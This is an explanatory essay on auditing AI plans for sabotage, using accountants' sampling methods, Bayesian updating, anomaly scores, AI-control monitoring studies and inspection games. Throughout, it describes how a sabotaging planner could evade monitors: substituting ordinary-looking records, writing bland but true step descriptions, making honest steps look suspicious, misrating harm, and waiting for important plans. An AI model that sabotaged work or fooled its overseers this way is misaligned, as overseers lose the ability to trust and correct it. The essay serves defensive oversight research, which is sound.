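The standards are more cautious about extending a sample. IAASA allows it as a possible response when a sample hasn't given a reasonable basis for a conclusion. GAO considers it generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it in advance, and forbids using the ordinary tables to evaluate the enlarged sample. Extending the sample gives a population with too many deviations a second chance to pass. Suppose the true deviation rate is 5%. An auditor who tests 45 items and accepts only a clean result will wrongly accept about 10% of the time. If they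 respond to a single deviation by testing 33 more items, and accept if those are clean, the rate of wrong acceptance rises to about 14%, even though the table lists one deviation in 78 items as acceptable.

An overseer can safely audit more steps after a clean result, as long as the plan stays sealed and the new draw is random, because each extra audit can only raise the chance of catching a bad step. But an overseer who finds something doubtful in one step would be wrong to keep drawing until the clean steps seem to outweigh it.

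A sample also can't reveal what is missing from the list it is drawn from. The PCAOB notes that an auditor who samples recorded debts will never find the unrecorded ones, and has to start from another source, such as later payments. Likewise, sampling the plan's 40 steps can't reveal that the planner sabotaged it by leaving out a backup or a safety test. The overseer has to sample from a separate list, such as the task's requirements, and check that the plan covers each sampled item.

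Accountants also rely on checks other than the sample. The PCAOB's standard includes a model that multiplies the chance that an error arises by the chance that each layer of checking misses it. If errors are certain to arise, internal controls miss half of them and the auditor's broader analysis misses 30% of those, the sample can miss a third of the remaining errors and the overall risk of missing an error will still be 5%. An overseer with good automated tests could reason the same way.

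An auditor who overestimates the other layers may test too few items to reach a conclusion, as FRC found some audit teams had done. FRC's own illustration of the method adds 60% confidence from controls to 30% from sampling to reach 90%. Under the multiplying model, two independent checks that miss 40% and 70% of errors would together miss 28%, which leaves 72% confidence. Even 72% may be too high if the planner is a saboteur. A flaw written to pass the automated tests may well get past a reviewer too, so the checks tend to fail together.

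### Drawing in proportion to size

A simple random draw gives a $10 invoice the same chance of being selected as a $10 million one. Auditors often prefer *monetary unit sampling*, in which they randomly select individual dollars and examine the items that contain them. Larger items contain more dollars, so auditors are more likely to examine them.

The usual procedure lines the items up end to end and selects dollars at a fixed interval from a random starting point. In the example plan, points of possible harm can stand in for dollars. The 40 steps add up to 240 points, so five audits give an interval of 240/5 = 48 points. The eight serious steps come first and cover points 1 to 80, and the ordinary steps cover the rest. If the random start is 17, the overseer selects points 17, 65, 113, 161 and 209, which fall in steps 2, 7, 15, 25 and 34.

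A serious step covers 10 of the 48 possible starting points, so it has a 20.8% chance of selection. An ordinary step covers 5, so it has a 10.4% chance. On average, the overseer audits 1.67 serious steps and 3.33 ordinary ones, compared with one and four under the even draw. Any step worth 48 points or more would always be selected.

This is a modest improvement against the planner from the first section, which sabotages one step to do the most expected harm. The planner's best choice is still a serious step, but the expected harm falls from 8.75 points to 7.92. Stratified sampling gives the overseer more control over the balance, because the overseer divides the steps into groups and chooses how many to draw from each.

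Monetary unit sampling has the same weakness as other methods that use fixed intervals. Step 1 covers points 1 to 10 and step 6 covers points 51 to 60, so eight of the possible starting points select both steps. If a planner sabotages both, the audit has a 25% chance of selecting at least one, compared with 41.7% for two serious steps that share no starting points. Shuffling the steps into a random order after the plan is sealed prevents the planner from arranging this overlap.

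Getting the sizes right is harder. GAO recommends the method mainly when the auditor is looking for overstatements and no item can be wrong by more than its recorded amount. The method will probably miss a $50,000 bill recorded as $50. Likewise, a step that could do 100 points of harm has only a 10.4% chance of selection if the overseer values it at 5 points. The planner should therefore have no say in the sizes, and the overseer should consider which minor-looking steps could do more harm than their labels suggest.

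GAO also uses the selections to estimate total error. A $100 error in a $1,000 item is a 10% error, so with an interval of $300,000 it projects to a total error of $30,000. By the same rule, one serious step in the example that turned out to be wholly bad would project to 48 points of harm, although the true total would be 10 if the planner sabotaged only that step.

### Applying the accountants' limit to a single flaw

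An accountant's method for choosing a sample size can also be used when the limit is one act of sabotage. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor makes enough draws that, if errors equalled the tolerable amount, the chance of finding none would be at most 5%. If the tolerable amount is a fraction f of the total, the sample size is the smallest n for which (1 − f)^n is at most 0.05.

FRC ran a common test case through the seven firms' sample-size calculators. The case was a high-risk balance of £31.5 million with £1.2 million of tolerable error and no evidence from other work. The calculators gave sample sizes from 71 to 79 items, and the formula gives 78. If the overseer of the plan tolerates less than 10 points of harm out of 240, so that sabotage of even one serious step is too much, the formula gives 71 draws for a plan with only 40 steps. The sampling interval would be 3.4 points, and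 since every step is worth at least 5, the overseer would audit all of them.

The PCAOB's standard reaches much the same conclusion without a formula. Auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk, for instance because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable amount, and sample only from the rest. An overseer that followed this rule and considered sabotage of any serious step unacceptable would have to audit all eight serious steps, but its budget covers only five. Sampling can't make up for the shortfall, so the overseer needs a larger budget, a smaller plan or some other way to limit what the serious steps can do.

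### How far a clean result should reassure

Suppose the overseer audits five random steps of the 40-step plan and finds nothing wrong. By the accountants' reasoning, this supports only a weak claim about how common flaws are. If 14 of the steps were bad, five audits would find at least one with 90% probability, so the overseer can conclude with 90% confidence only that fewer than 14 are bad. That doesn't help against a planner that needed only one or two bad steps.

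The overseer would usually rather know how likely it is that this plan contains sabotage. That depends on how likely it was before the audit, and *Bayes' rule* gives the way to update it. Say the overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that the planner has sabotaged two steps. Out of 1,000 such plans, 100 would contain sabotage and 900 would be honest. If the overseer recognises every flaw it draws, five audits expose about 24 of the 100. That leaves 976 plans with clean results, of which 76 contain sabotage:

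probability of sabotage after a clean result = 76 / 976 ≈ 7.8%.

At a 60% recognition rate, the suspicion falls only to 8.7%. Bringing it below 1% would take 28 clean audits with perfect recognition. At 60% recognition, even a clean audit of the whole plan would leave it at about 1.7%.

The calculation assumes that honest plans always pass, which overstates how strongly a clean result indicates honesty. If a tenth of honest plans fail the audit because of ordinary mistakes, the suspicion after five clean audits with perfect recognition is 8.6%.

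The probability that a plan is free of sabotage after a clean result depends on the overseer's initial suspicion as well as the confidence level. For example, 27 clean audits provide 90% confidence against two bad steps. After the same clean audits, the plan is 98.9% likely to be free of sabotage if the overseer began with a 10% suspicion, 90.9% likely if the suspicion was 50%, and only 52.6% likely if it was 90%. FRC describes a test at 95% confidence as meaning, to the auditor, a 95% probability that the balance has no material misstatement, but the sampling formula alone doesn't support that reading.

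Five clean audits will rarely change the decision to approve or reject a plan. They lower the estimated chance of sabotage from 10% to 7.8%, which matters only to an overseer who would reject a plan at 10% but accept it at 7.8%. Most of the audits' value comes from exposing sabotaged plans and from whatever deterrence they provide.

A long clean record is much stronger evidence against habitual sabotage than against rare or selective sabotage. If the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a planner puts two flaws in every plan, ten clean audits in a row reduce that chance to 0.7%, assuming auditors recognize every flaw in the steps they check. If the suspicion is instead that the planner sabotages one plan in 100 at random, the same record reduces the 10% only to 9.8%. Clean audits of routine plans provide almost no evidence about whether a planner is waiting to sabotage a plan important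 enough to be worth the risk, because an honest planner would pass those audits too.

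## Targeting suspicious or serious steps

Drawing in proportion to size favours steps that could do more harm, but takes no account of how likely each step is to be bad. An overseer with only five audits can weigh both by ranking the steps before drawing any. Roughly,

value of auditing a step = chance the step is bad × recognition rate × harm the audit would prevent.

If the recognition rate is the same for every step, auditors should check a step with a 1% chance of being bad and 100 points of possible harm before a step with a 10% chance and 5 points.

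### Signals of suspicion and consequence

A common way to estimate whether a step is bad is to compute an *anomaly score*, which measures how far the step departs from normal. Xia and colleagues compute one for each step of an outsourced training run. They use two figures from the provider's records, the change in the model's *loss* (its error on the training data) since the previous step and how far the step moved the model's parameters. They divide each figure's distance from its median for the run by a measure of how much that figure usually varies, then add the two results.

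A plan written in prose or code has no loss, but the overseer can look for comparable oddities, such as a step far longer than its neighbours or one that opens files the task doesn't mention. Most odd steps will be harmless, so a high score is only a reason to check a step. In Xia and colleagues' system, the auditor uses the score to help choose which steps to recompute, but judges whether a step passes only by the recomputation.

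The harm an audit would prevent depends on how much the overseer could repair later. Catching a step that would garble a draft report saves only the work of fixing it, while catching one that would delete the only copy of a year's records prevents a loss no one could repair. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, give permanently deleted files and emails sent to the wrong person as examples of errors whose harm goes far beyond lost time. They suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent usually is.

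A flaw in a step also does more damage, and takes more work to undo, when many later steps depend on that step. If 20 steps use a table that step 4 produces, a flaw in step 4 can spoil all 20, and someone has to redo them. The overseer can count the dependent steps by looking at the inputs each step declares.

### Splitting the audits between flagged and other steps

An overseer who fully trusted its ranking would audit the top five steps and ignore the rest. Xia and colleagues use a form of stratified sampling that keeps some audits for the rest. Suppose the overseer flags h of the N steps and draws s₁ audits at random from the flagged steps. It then draws another s₂ from all the steps it hasn't yet selected, flagged or not. If k steps are bad and the overseer has flagged j of them,

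hit probability = 1 − [C(h − j, s₁) / C(h, s₁)] × [C(N − s₁ − k, s₂) / C(N − s₁, s₂)].

The first bracket is the chance that the draw from the flagged steps misses every bad step, and the second is the chance that the remaining audits miss them too. If the overseer audits so many flagged steps that at least one must be bad, the hit probability is 1.

Suppose the overseer of the 40-step plan audits three of the eight flagged steps at random, then two of the 37 steps not yet audited. If both bad steps are flagged, the first draw misses them with probability 20/56 and the second with probability 595/666. Together the draws miss both bad steps 31.9% of the time, so the chance of auditing at least one is 68.1%. If neither bad step is flagged, only the last two audits can find one, and the chance falls to 10.7%.

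| Selection rule (five audits, two bad steps) | Both flagged | One flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw from all 40 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Three flagged, two from the other 37 | 68.1% | 44.2% | 10.7% |
| All five flagged | 89.3% | 62.5% | 0% |

All three rules do equally well on average (23.7%) against a saboteur who places the two flaws at random, as they do with a single flaw. This is because neither flaw is on a flagged step 63.6% of the time. Flags therefore raise the hit probability only if bad steps are more likely to be flagged than other steps.

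A fifth of the steps are flagged, so if the plan has a single flaw, auditing only flagged steps gives the best chance of a hit when the flaw is more than 20% likely to be on one of them. If that likelihood is 50%, for instance, the chance of a hit is 31.3% with all five audits on flagged steps, 23.1% with the three–two split and 12.5% with an even draw. The reason to keep two audits for the other steps is therefore that the flags may be unreliable, or that the planner may have learned where they are.

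### How well anomaly scores worked in training runs

Xia and colleagues found that their flags worked for one kind of tampering and failed for another. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. At chosen steps, they either quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model, or skipped the update. The auditor flagged the 15% of steps with the highest scores and gave them 80% of the audits.

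In six 200-step runs of the larger model, each with five bad steps, the flagged group contained nine of the 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate but only one of the 15 skipped updates. Flagging steps at random would have caught about two of each kind. Skipped updates, which have size zero, may not have stood out because the learning rate falls during training, so honest updates can also become very small.

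With ten audits, the formula gives a 64.0% chance of drawing a bad step in each of the learning-rate runs, compared with 22.8% for an even draw. For skipped updates, the chance is 30.5% in one run and 5.2% in each of the other two.

The next experiment tested whether better targeting saves time. Xia and colleagues trained the smaller model for 100 steps, once honestly and three times with tampering. For each kind of tampering, they calculated how many steps an audit would need to draw to have at least a 90% chance of including a bad one. They then timed audits of those sizes on the honest run, because an audit of a tampered run stops at the first bad step, which would have made the times hard to compare.

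| Tampering | Bad steps flagged | Audits, even draw | Audits, split draw | Change in median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s to 135 s (−49%) |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s to 63 s (−67%) |
| 5 updates skipped | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s to 365 s (+38%) |

In the skipped-update case, the auditor checks all 15 flagged steps, finds nothing, and has to draw another 31. In the first case, the split draw needs 68% fewer audits but cuts the time by only 49%. Each audit recomputes a stretch of training, so the auditor repeats work when these stretches overlap. The timings are rough because they all come from a single honest training run, and most of the medians come from only three audits.

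A larger problem is that Xia and colleagues chose the budgets of 12 and 6 knowing which steps were bad. They acknowledge that a real auditor would not know how many steps are bad or how many of those are flagged. A wrong guess can greatly reduce the chance of selecting a bad step. Suppose an auditor chooses 12 audits because they expect five steps with a quadrupled learning rate, but the provider skips five updates instead. By the formula, the split draw has a 10.9% chance of selecting a skipped update, compared with 48.0% for an even draw of the same size. The real verifier would do better than these figures because it also recomputes some of the steps before each selected one.

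Simulations had suggested much larger savings. When Xia and colleagues simulated signals that put nearly every bad step in the flagged group, an auditor looking for five bad steps out of 200 needed 13 audits instead of 74. In the real runs of that length, the auditor needed 19 audits when the learning rate was quadrupled, and 92, 33 and 92 in the three runs with skipped updates. An overseer should therefore test a suspicion score on several kinds of real tampering before using it to choose most of the steps to audit.

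### Screening every action with cheap rules

Simple rules can screen every action an agent takes and pass only some to an expensive auditor. Research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, similarly combines cheap screening of everything with a limited number of human audits.

Zhang, Yang and Xu built a system of this kind for agents that use software tools (*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, 2026). Some of its rules match a single action, such as a shell command that fits a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, a language model reads the agent's recent log and judges the action before it happens. The system stops the agent after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

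The rules began as a single instruction to audit every action that could change something or send information out. Another language model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs the system had missed and harmless runs it had flagged. Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 81 harmful and 68 safe recorded runs of agents doing office tasks.

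| What the auditor examined | Audits per run | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8.15 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Actions picked by the original rule | 6.64 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Actions picked by the revised rules | 2.33 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

The revised rules cut the number of audits by 71% and lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. The original rule led to almost three times as many audits as the revised rules but detected half as many harmful runs. Some of that difference may come from the auditor's better instructions, because the revisions changed the rules and the instructions together.

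Zhang and colleagues examined the ten harmful runs that only the full audit had detected. In five, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by element number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor had examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently, so better selection would have fixed only the first five misses.

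The detection rates also include logs that the model provider's safety filter refused to process because of their harmful content, since Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. If they had ignored refusals, the detection rate would have been at least 55.6% with the revised rules and at least 64.2% when auditing everything. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but a refusal is weak evidence of how well the auditor understands what it reads.

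The false alarm rate was less stable than the table suggests. The revised system flagged 24.2% of safe runs in a separate set of recordings used to check the rules during development. An overseer screening for sabotage may also never have seen a confirmed case, so it would lack the known failures that made the revisions possible.

### Placing checks where errors would spread

*BRA-Audit* targets consequences instead of suspicious behaviour. In a run with several agents, it gives each output a weight:

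weight = rounds since its author's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

It then places checks where they would stop the most unchecked weight from reaching later work. Suppose six outputs with weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 form a chain, each building on the one before, and every author was last audited one round ago. An audit of the third output also covers the two before it, so it clears 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 points of weight for each of the three outputs that follow, or 45 in total. Auditing the first output clears only 30, and auditing the fifth only 20. A single check therefore works best near the middle, where it covers much of the earlier work and still protects much of the later work.

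In the experiments, a fifth of the agents were instructed to make the task fail by spreading false claims or corrupted results. On a set of logic questions, this cut accuracy from 92.0% to 39.3%. Auditing 40% of the outputs raised it to 82.0% when the outputs were chosen at random and 86.0% when *BRA-Audit* chose them. When the task was to generate research ideas, the score was 0.377 out of 1 without audits, 0.821 with random audits and 0.902 with *BRA-Audit*. Most of the recovery therefore came from auditing at all, and choosing the outputs better added 4 percentage points on the logic questions and about 0.08 on the research task. The malicious agents in these experiments are easier to defend against than an agent that times its errors to avoid audits.

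On a third set of tasks, *BRA-Audit* scored 0.821 with the full weight. Removing the number of dependents from the weight lowered the score to 0.793, and removing the time since the last audit lowered it to 0.758. The time since the last audit was thus at least as useful a signal as the number of dependents.

More audits also reduced the amount of work that had to be redone. On the logic questions, a system that audited a fifth of the outputs used about 740 tokens on audits and 2,840 on redoing work, while one that audited everything used 5,570 and 940. But auditing everything raised false alarms in 12% to 16% of runs with no malicious agents, while auditing a fifth raised none. Five audits for 40 steps is less than a fifth, so an overseer in the example should expect to redo a lot of work whenever an audit finds a flaw.

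Zhou and colleagues use the cost of redoing work to decide when a person should check an agent. Their model assumes that each step has a known chance of being correct and that after one error everything that follows is wrong too. If a check finds a problem, the user goes back to the last verified step, inspects the later ones in order until they find the first error, and corrects it. The agent then redoes the work from there. If the user has verified step i and next checks step j, the expected time to finish is

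time to check step j
+ chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct × expected time to finish from j
+ the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of the chance that the first error is at m × (time to find and correct it + time to redo steps m to j + expected time to finish from m − 1).

A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the next check that minimises this total. It tends to schedule more checks when errors are frequent or rework is slow, and fewer when checking is slow.

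Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Runs took about 29% less time when the error came early and 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late. Every run in the comparison contained an error, which probably exaggerates the average benefit. The accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues used imply that about a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks on those runs only add time.

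Participants did not always judge correctly where to check. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

The model has two problems to fix before an overseer can use it against sabotage. It measures errors only in time, so a deleted archive counts as a few seconds of rework. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible actions to future work. The model also takes each step's error rate from past performance, which predicts sabotage poorly.

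### How well automatic tools find the faulty step

An overseer could also ask an AI tool to name the faulty step and audit that one first. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to do this while a run is in progress. After each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the step that went wrong. The correct answer is the earliest step that could have saved the run if corrected, similar to the critical error in *TRAJDEBUG*.

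On held-out runs, the trained model identified the faulty step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model tested, identified the faulty step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of sound ones. The comparison did not include the strongest models now available, which may do better. The trained model was much less accurate on open-ended tasks than on mathematics and coding, where the faulty step is easier to identify.

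*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step that caused a run to fail. The tool traces how errors pass from one step to another, to distinguish the step that introduced an error from later steps that inherited it. It then checks whether correcting a suspected step would fix the result. It found the right step in 46.0% of automatically generated cases and 29.1% of harder, hand-made ones, even though it was given only runs known to have failed. An overseer deciding whether to approve a plan usually has no failed result to work back from.

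Even a tool with these error rates could be valuable if it worked equally well on sabotage. Suppose the 40-step plan has one flaw, and the overseer audits the step the tool flags and chooses the other four steps at random. A tool that is right 29.1% of the time raises the chance of auditing the flawed step from 12.5% to 36%, and one that is right 59.5% of the time raises it to 64%. If a saboteur fooled the tool every time, the chance would fall only from 12.5% to 10.3%, so using one audit on a bad suggestion does little harm.

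It is unclear how often the tools would be right about sabotage, because both studies mostly test accidents. Some of the errors in *AgentForesight* arose naturally. The researchers inserted others into sound runs and discarded any that the agents later recovered from, so every remaining error made the run fail. A saboteur would prefer a flaw that leaves the visible result correct, such as a backdoor in a working program, so there would be no failure to trace.

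### When the planner writes the evidence

The main weakness of all these signals is that the overseer computes them largely from material the planner wrote. To test how a provider could exploit this, Xia and colleagues took the records of a 200-step run and replaced the figures for the five bad steps with ordinary-looking ones. None of the five then appeared in the flagged group, and the auditor needed 92 audits for a 90% chance of drawing a bad step, compared with 74 if every step had been equally likely to be drawn. Sealing the records can't prevent this substitution.

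Such a lie is risky in a training run, because recomputing the step would expose it. A planner that describes a step in prose can avoid that risk by giving a bland but true description. For example, "update the access settings" could accurately describe a step that lets an outsider in.

The planner can also make honest steps look suspicious. If it writes eight sound steps so oddly that the overseer flags them, and three of the five audits go to those steps, the chance of auditing at least one of two bad steps elsewhere falls from 23.7% under an even draw to 10.7%. People who face risk-based audits can learn to exploit them in similar ways. The planner can also make a step look less important by omitting it from the input list of a later step that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the agent's log, but they note that a compromised agent may record misleading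 reasoning in it from the start.

The overseer can reduce this problem by relying on facts it can establish without the planner's help, such as which permissions a step uses, which files it changes in a test run and who receives the data. These facts are better evidence of what a step could do than of whether it is bad. A planner can make a change of permissions sound routine, but hiding the change is much harder. Flags for seriousness should therefore be more reliable than scores for suspicion. Rafi and colleagues' tool partly addresses the weakness of suspicion scores. Before it looks at an agent's intermediate steps, it uses the task, the available tools and the final output to work out how the work should have gone, so that the agent's own reasoning doesn't shape that expectation.

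Some audits should also go to steps chosen at random, whether or not they are flagged. In one trial on the larger model, Xia and colleagues planted a skipped update among 100 steps, and the auditor's sample of ten included it only because some of the ten were chosen at random. Their rule gives 80% of the audits to flagged steps and rounds up, which can leave no random audits when the total is small. An overseer with four audits, for example, would use all of them on flagged steps. Fixing the number of random audits in advance avoids this.

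Even when flags are based on sound facts, a planner that knows the rule can use them to predict where the overseer will look. Suppose the overseer draws three audits from the eight serious steps and two from all the steps left. Each serious step then has a 40.9% chance of being audited, and each ordinary step 5.4%. If the overseer recognises every flaw in the steps it audits, and the planner sabotages one step and faces no penalty, the expected harm is 5.9 points from a serious step and 4.7 from an ordinary one. The planner therefore still chooses a serious step, but does less harm than the 8.75 points expected under an even draw. Putting all five audits on serious steps would let through slightly less harm, 5 points, but the planner would sabotage an ordinary step and never be caught.

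## Setting audit probabilities against an opponent who knows them

The three–two split was a guess. An overseer can improve on it by working out what a planner that knew the audit probabilities would do, then choosing the probabilities for which the planner's best option does the least harm.

### The inspection game

Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* traces the arms-control version of this problem to work by Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler in the 1960s. The simplest version of the audit problem has one step. The overseer decides whether to audit it, the planner decides whether to sabotage it, and neither sees the other's choice.

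Suppose an audit takes 2 points of effort from the overseer and always exposes sabotage in time. If sabotage goes undetected, the overseer loses 10 points and the planner gains 10. A planner that gets caught loses 10. Each cell below gives the overseer's payoff and then the planner's.

| | Planner is honest | Planner sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −2, 0 | −2, −10 |
| Overseer does not audit | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |

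No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the planner is always honest, the overseer saves effort by not auditing. The planner then does better by sabotaging, so auditing becomes worthwhile again. Once the overseer audits, the planner does better by being honest, and the cycle repeats. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides randomise and neither can gain by changing its own probabilities.

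If the overseer audits with probability p, the planner averages −10p + 10(1 − p) points from sabotage and 0 from honesty, so it is indifferent when p = 1/2. If the planner sabotages with probability q, the overseer loses an average of 10q points by not auditing and 2 by auditing, so it is indifferent when q = 1/5. In equilibrium, the overseer audits half the time, the planner sabotages a fifth of the time, and the overseer loses 2 points on average.

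The overseer's audit rate depends on what the planner stands to gain and lose, and the planner's sabotage rate depends on the resources the overseer spends on audits.

### Publishing the odds and keeping the draw secret

The overseer can do better by announcing the audit probability and sticking to it, without revealing the outcome of each random draw. If it commits to auditing 51% of the time, sabotage loses the planner 0.2 points on average, so the planner stays honest. The overseer then loses points only from auditing, about 1.02 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

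The hard part is keeping the commitment, because every audit looks like wasted effort once the planner is honest. An overseer that secretly skips audits is back in the original game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes Maschler's version, in which the inspector uses a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect. An overseer of AI plans could use a public random number, as in the sealing protocols, and record that it carried out every audit the number required.

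*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) compares publishing the audit probabilities to publishing a cryptographic algorithm, which should remain secure when everyone knows how it works. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for overseeing AI and defends it as a cautious assumption. Outsiders can often learn part of an audit policy, such as which kinds of sample get rechecked, and a rule that works despite such a leak will probably also work if nothing leaks.

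An overseer who assumes the planner knows the audit probabilities usually loses nothing if it doesn't. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies *security games*, in which a defender with limited resources protects several targets and an attacker picks one. Los Angeles airport has used such models to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals have used them to choose flights. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker can observe it. The paper shows that in many other security games, including those where the defender can cover any combination of targets up to its budget, the best strategy against an attacker who can observe it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who can't. This result does not hold when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

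### The equalising rule

With several possible targets, the planner will choose the one with the highest expected gain. Some audits of the other targets may be unnecessary because the planner would avoid those targets with fewer audits, so the overseer should move the excess to the planner's preferred target until all the targets worth attacking offer the same expected gain. Targets that offer less than this even without audits should get none. Blocki and colleagues prove a result of this form for a model with one audit and an adjustable punishment. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several audits, with a separate punishment for each target.

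Suppose the planner wants to do as much harm as possible and faces no penalty beyond losing the plan. If step i could do h points of harm and u is the expected harm the overseer wants to allow everywhere, then

audit probability for step i = 1 − u/h, or zero if h is less than u.

The overseer chooses the u at which these probabilities add up to the audit budget. In the 40-step plan, let a be the audit probability for each of the eight serious steps and b the probability for each of the 32 ordinary ones. The overseer needs

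10(1 − a) = 5(1 − b) and 8a + 32b = 5.

The first equation gives b = 2a − 1. Substituting that into the second gives 72a = 37, so a is 51.4% and b is 2.8%. The expected harm is 4.86 points whichever step the planner sabotages. To achieve these probabilities, the overseer audits five random serious steps with probability 1/9, and otherwise audits four random serious steps and one random ordinary step.

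| Selection rule (five audits, one sabotaged step) | Chance of auditing each serious step | Chance of auditing each ordinary step | Planner's best target | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 12.5% | 12.5% | Serious | 8.75 |
| In proportion to size | 20.8% | 10.4% | Serious | 7.92 |
| Three serious, two from the rest | 40.9% | 5.4% | Serious | 5.91 |
| All five serious | 62.5% | 0% | Ordinary | 5.00 |
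| Equalising rule | 51.4% | 2.8% | Either | 4.86 |

The equalising rule is only slightly better than auditing only the serious steps. Four audits, all on serious steps, would already hold the expected harm to 5 points, with each audit cutting it by 1.25 points. After that, ordinary steps are just as attractive to the planner as serious ones, so the fifth audit has to be spread across all 40 steps and cuts the harm by only 0.14 points.

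The equalising rule has a larger advantage for detection. Auditing only serious steps never catches the planner, but the equalising rule leaves the planner indifferent between serious and ordinary steps. If the overseer then lowers the audit probability for serious steps to 51% and shifts the difference to ordinary ones, a serious step becomes the planner's best target by a small margin. Expected harm rises to 4.90 points, but the overseer catches the planner 51% of the time.

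These figures assume that the overseer recognises every flaw in the steps it audits. If it recognises 80% of them or fewer, a serious step is at least as attractive to the planner as an unaudited ordinary one, even when all five audits go to serious steps. The best rule therefore puts all five there. At 60%, the planner sabotages a serious step and the expected harm is 6.25 points.

### Unknown motives and multiple flaws

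The 4.86-point limit holds whatever the planner's motives, because one flaw does that much expected harm wherever the planner puts it. Knowing the motives can still help the overseer reduce the harm. If the planner only wants some sabotage to succeed and doesn't care how much harm it does, the overseer can audit all steps with almost equal probability, slightly favouring serious ones. The planner then picks an ordinary step, and the expected harm falls to about 4.4 points. But if the planner does want to cause harm, the same rule allows almost 8.75 points of expected harm.

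A planner that sabotages several steps is a bigger problem. Suppose the overseer rejects the whole plan if it finds any flaw, and the planner faces no other penalty. Under the equalising rule, the overseer audits at most one ordinary step. A planner that sabotages 18 of them escapes detection half the time and then does 90 points of harm, for an expected harm of 45 points. The most expected harm it could do is 25.4 points against an even draw and about 27 against the three–two split, the latter by sabotaging 12 ordinary steps.

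A plan with 18 flaws might well fail simpler checks before any audit, so 45 points may overstate the danger. But an overseer who isn't sure the planner will stop at one flaw has good reason to prefer something like the three–two split, which allows about one more point of harm from a single flaw but much less from many.

### When the harm ratings are wrong

The equalising rule relies heavily on accurate harm ratings. If a step rated at 5 points of harm could actually do 10, the overseer audits it only 2.8% of the time, and a planner that knows the step's true harm can expect to do 9.7 points of harm. That is worse than the 8.75 points expected under an even draw, which uses no ratings.

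Letting the planner supply the ratings is even worse, because the planner can choose the errors. If it labels one serious step as ordinary, the overseer recalculates for seven serious steps and 33 ordinary ones and audits the mislabelled step 4.1% of the time. Sabotaging that step then does 9.6 points of expected harm. If the planner instead rates 16 harmless steps as serious, the overseer spreads its five audits over 24 steps, and sabotaging a truly serious step does 7.9 points of expected harm, up from 4.86.

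*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language model agents systematically inflated their stated confidence when it affected how a system allocated resources among them. They inflated it much less when they had help calculating their payoffs under scoring schemes that reward accurate reports. However, the guarantees for the paper's proposed scheme assume that the operator controls and correctly models what an agent gains from its report, and a saboteur's gain comes from outside the scheme.

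Even honest ratings are hard to produce. Kim and colleagues list estimating payoffs among the main obstacles to using security games for AI, and note that it is unclear how to represent a vulnerability as a target when it is spread across several parts of a task. For example, the three separate permissions that together expose a database would each get a low rating, so the equalising rule would seldom audit any of them.

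An overseer can limit the damage by basing its ratings on facts it can check for itself and by using the highest plausible harm where the estimate is uncertain. If the highest plausible harm is 10 points for every step, the equalising rule gives each step the same chance of being audited.

### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

So far there has been one planner. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, considers a large population of agents, such as people applying for benefits, each of whom reports a type and receives a payment that depends on the report. The principal, who plays the overseer's part, commits to an audit probability for each possible report. A false report of type k then earns

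payment for k − audit probability for k × penalty for k.

The principal sets the audit probability at (payment − u)/penalty, which keeps the gain from lying at u. This is the equalising rule again, with the penalty included. Agents tell the truth if their honest payment is more than u and lie if it is less.

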